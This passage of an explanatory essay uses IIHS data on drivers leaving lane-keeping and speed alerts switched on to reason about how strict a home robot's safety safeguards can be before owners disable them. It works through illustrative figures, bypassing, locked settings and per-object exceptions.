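Carmakers have since found ways to get drivers to leave safety systems on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, checked the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. All the cars had a system that warns drivers or steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane. The system was on in 51 percent of the 983 vehicles in IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) and in 87 percent of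 the nearly 2,400 vehicles in its *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024).

Several things about the systems had changed:

- In just over half of the newer vehicles, drivers had to go through a settings menu to turn the system off. In the earlier study, most could do it with one button.
- More manufacturers used vibrations in the seat or steering wheel instead of beeps, or let the driver choose.
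- Almost all of the newer systems could steer the car back into its lane. The most common type in the earlier study only gave warnings.

These changes probably helped, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The two studies covered different cars, from nine manufacturers in the first and six in the second, and drivers may have become more used to such systems between them. Several design changes also arrived together, so nobody can work out how much each contributed. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, found that use ranged from 56 to 99 percent depending on the manufacturer, a wider gap than the one between the two studies. Design may explain much of that gap, but different brands also attract different buyers.

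Putting the setting in a menu can also raise the figure even if drivers are no happier with the system, because some will never find it. The figure includes systems that were only partly on. In 11 percent of the vehicles in the newer study, only the warnings were active, although the system could also steer.

An older study of Hondas, mentioned in the 2017 article, found lane warnings on in only a third of the cars, but forward collision warnings on in all but one of the same cars. A general dislike of safety technology is therefore unlikely to explain why drivers turned lane warnings off. Lane warnings can alert drivers often in ordinary driving, when there is no immediate danger, and they were usually easier to disable than collision warnings.

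The newer study also checked alerts that tell drivers they are over the speed limit. Visual alerts were on in 71 percent of vehicles, but audible ones were on in only 14 percent of the vehicles that had them. Drivers may not have turned the sound off in all of the other 86 percent, because IIHS recommends delivering cars with the alerts enabled, which suggests that some cars arrive with them off.

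The visual alert is more popular but may not be more useful, because a driver can easily miss a symbol on a screen. At these rates of use, visual alerts prevent more speeding overall only if each one is more than about a fifth as effective as an audible one (14 divided by 71).

### Use multiplied by effectiveness

The same calculation applies to a robot. If a safeguard prevents a share e of injuries while it is on, and it is on for a share u of the time, it prevents a share u × e of injuries overall. The illustration below uses the rates of use from the two lane studies as shares of time. The effectiveness figures are invented.

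| | Strict safeguard | Milder safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented while on | 95% | 80% |
| Time switched on | 51% | 87% |
| Injuries prevented overall | 48% | 70% |

Of every 100 injuries that would happen without a safeguard, the strict one leaves about 52 and the milder one about 30. The strict safeguard prevents more only if

u(strict) × e(strict) > u(mild) × e(mild).

With these numbers, the stricter safeguard would have to be on more than 0.87 × 0.80 / 0.95, or about 73 percent, of the time. A designer who makes a safeguard stricter can therefore accept some drop in use, but here only about 14 percentage points.

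The formula assumes that the robot is equally dangerous whenever it runs. Suppose the owner disables the strict safeguard only while the children are at school. The 51 percent of the time that the safeguard is on might include 90 percent of the danger, so it would prevent about 86 percent of injuries, more than the milder safeguard would. If the owner instead disables it when the house is full of visitors, because the robot keeps stopping, it might cover only 20 percent of the danger and prevent 19 percent of injuries.

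The second pattern seems more likely. A robot that treats everything unfamiliar as a person will stop most often when bags are in the hallway and toys are on the floor, which is also when guests and children are around. Factory workers show a similar pattern. In the newer German survey, 63 percent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as work for which people most often bypass guards, and this work can bring their hands close to moving parts.

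An average also leaves out which households the milder setting would harm. Suppose the 51 percent is a share of homes, so that about half of all households always leave the strict safeguard on. If the manufacturer replaces it with the milder one to keep other households from switching the safeguard off, injuries in the homes that always left it on would rise from 5 percent of their original level to 20 percent, four times as many.

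Offering both settings could avoid this. If 51 homes in 100 keep the strict setting, 36 choose the milder one and 13 turn everything off, the safeguards prevent 77 percent of injuries. But some households that would have tolerated the strict setting will choose the milder one. If more than about half of the 51 do so, the share of injuries prevented falls below 74 percent, which is still above the 70 percent prevented when only the milder setting is offered.

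### Safeguards without an off switch

The strict safeguard would prevent 95 percent of injuries if nobody could disable it, which is a strong argument for leaving out the off switch. Another is the risk to people other than the owner. A driver who bypassed the seat-belt interlock mainly endangered themselves, but an owner who disables a robot's safeguard makes that decision for a toddler and every visitor. The US rule on automatic emergency braking bars a general off switch, and many cars already give drivers no way to disable front crash prevention. IIHS found it switched on in 96 percent of vehicles.

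People can still bypass a locked setting, as the duct tape shows. In the illustration, a locked strict safeguard prevents more injuries than the milder one unless more than about 27 percent of owners bypass it. If 41 percent did, as the newspaper column claimed for the interlock, the strict safeguard would prevent only 56 percent of injuries.

Owners can also stop using the robot altogether, and the formula is misleading in that case. An unused robot injures nobody, so a safeguard that made every owner give up the robot would appear perfect. Anyone choosing between designs has to count the lost help separately. For someone who relies on the robot to get through the day, that loss could outweigh a small risk of injury.

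Sometimes a person must also be able to overrule the robot at once, for instance when it has stopped in the only doorway and someone needs to get out. A release that lets people push the robot by hand would meet this need without letting the robot drive with its safeguards off.

To handle everyday false alarms, a manufacturer could lock the minimum distance and speed limit that apply near a recognized person, but let the owner relax the rule for one object at a time, for example by marking the black-bordered rug as floor or the laundry basket as a basket. IIHS suggests that speed alerts could switch back on each time the driver starts the car, and a robot could cancel an exception after one trip or once the object has moved. Exceptions that expire too quickly would bring back the daily question about the toaster, so a fixed rug should keep its exception much longer than a heap in the hallway.
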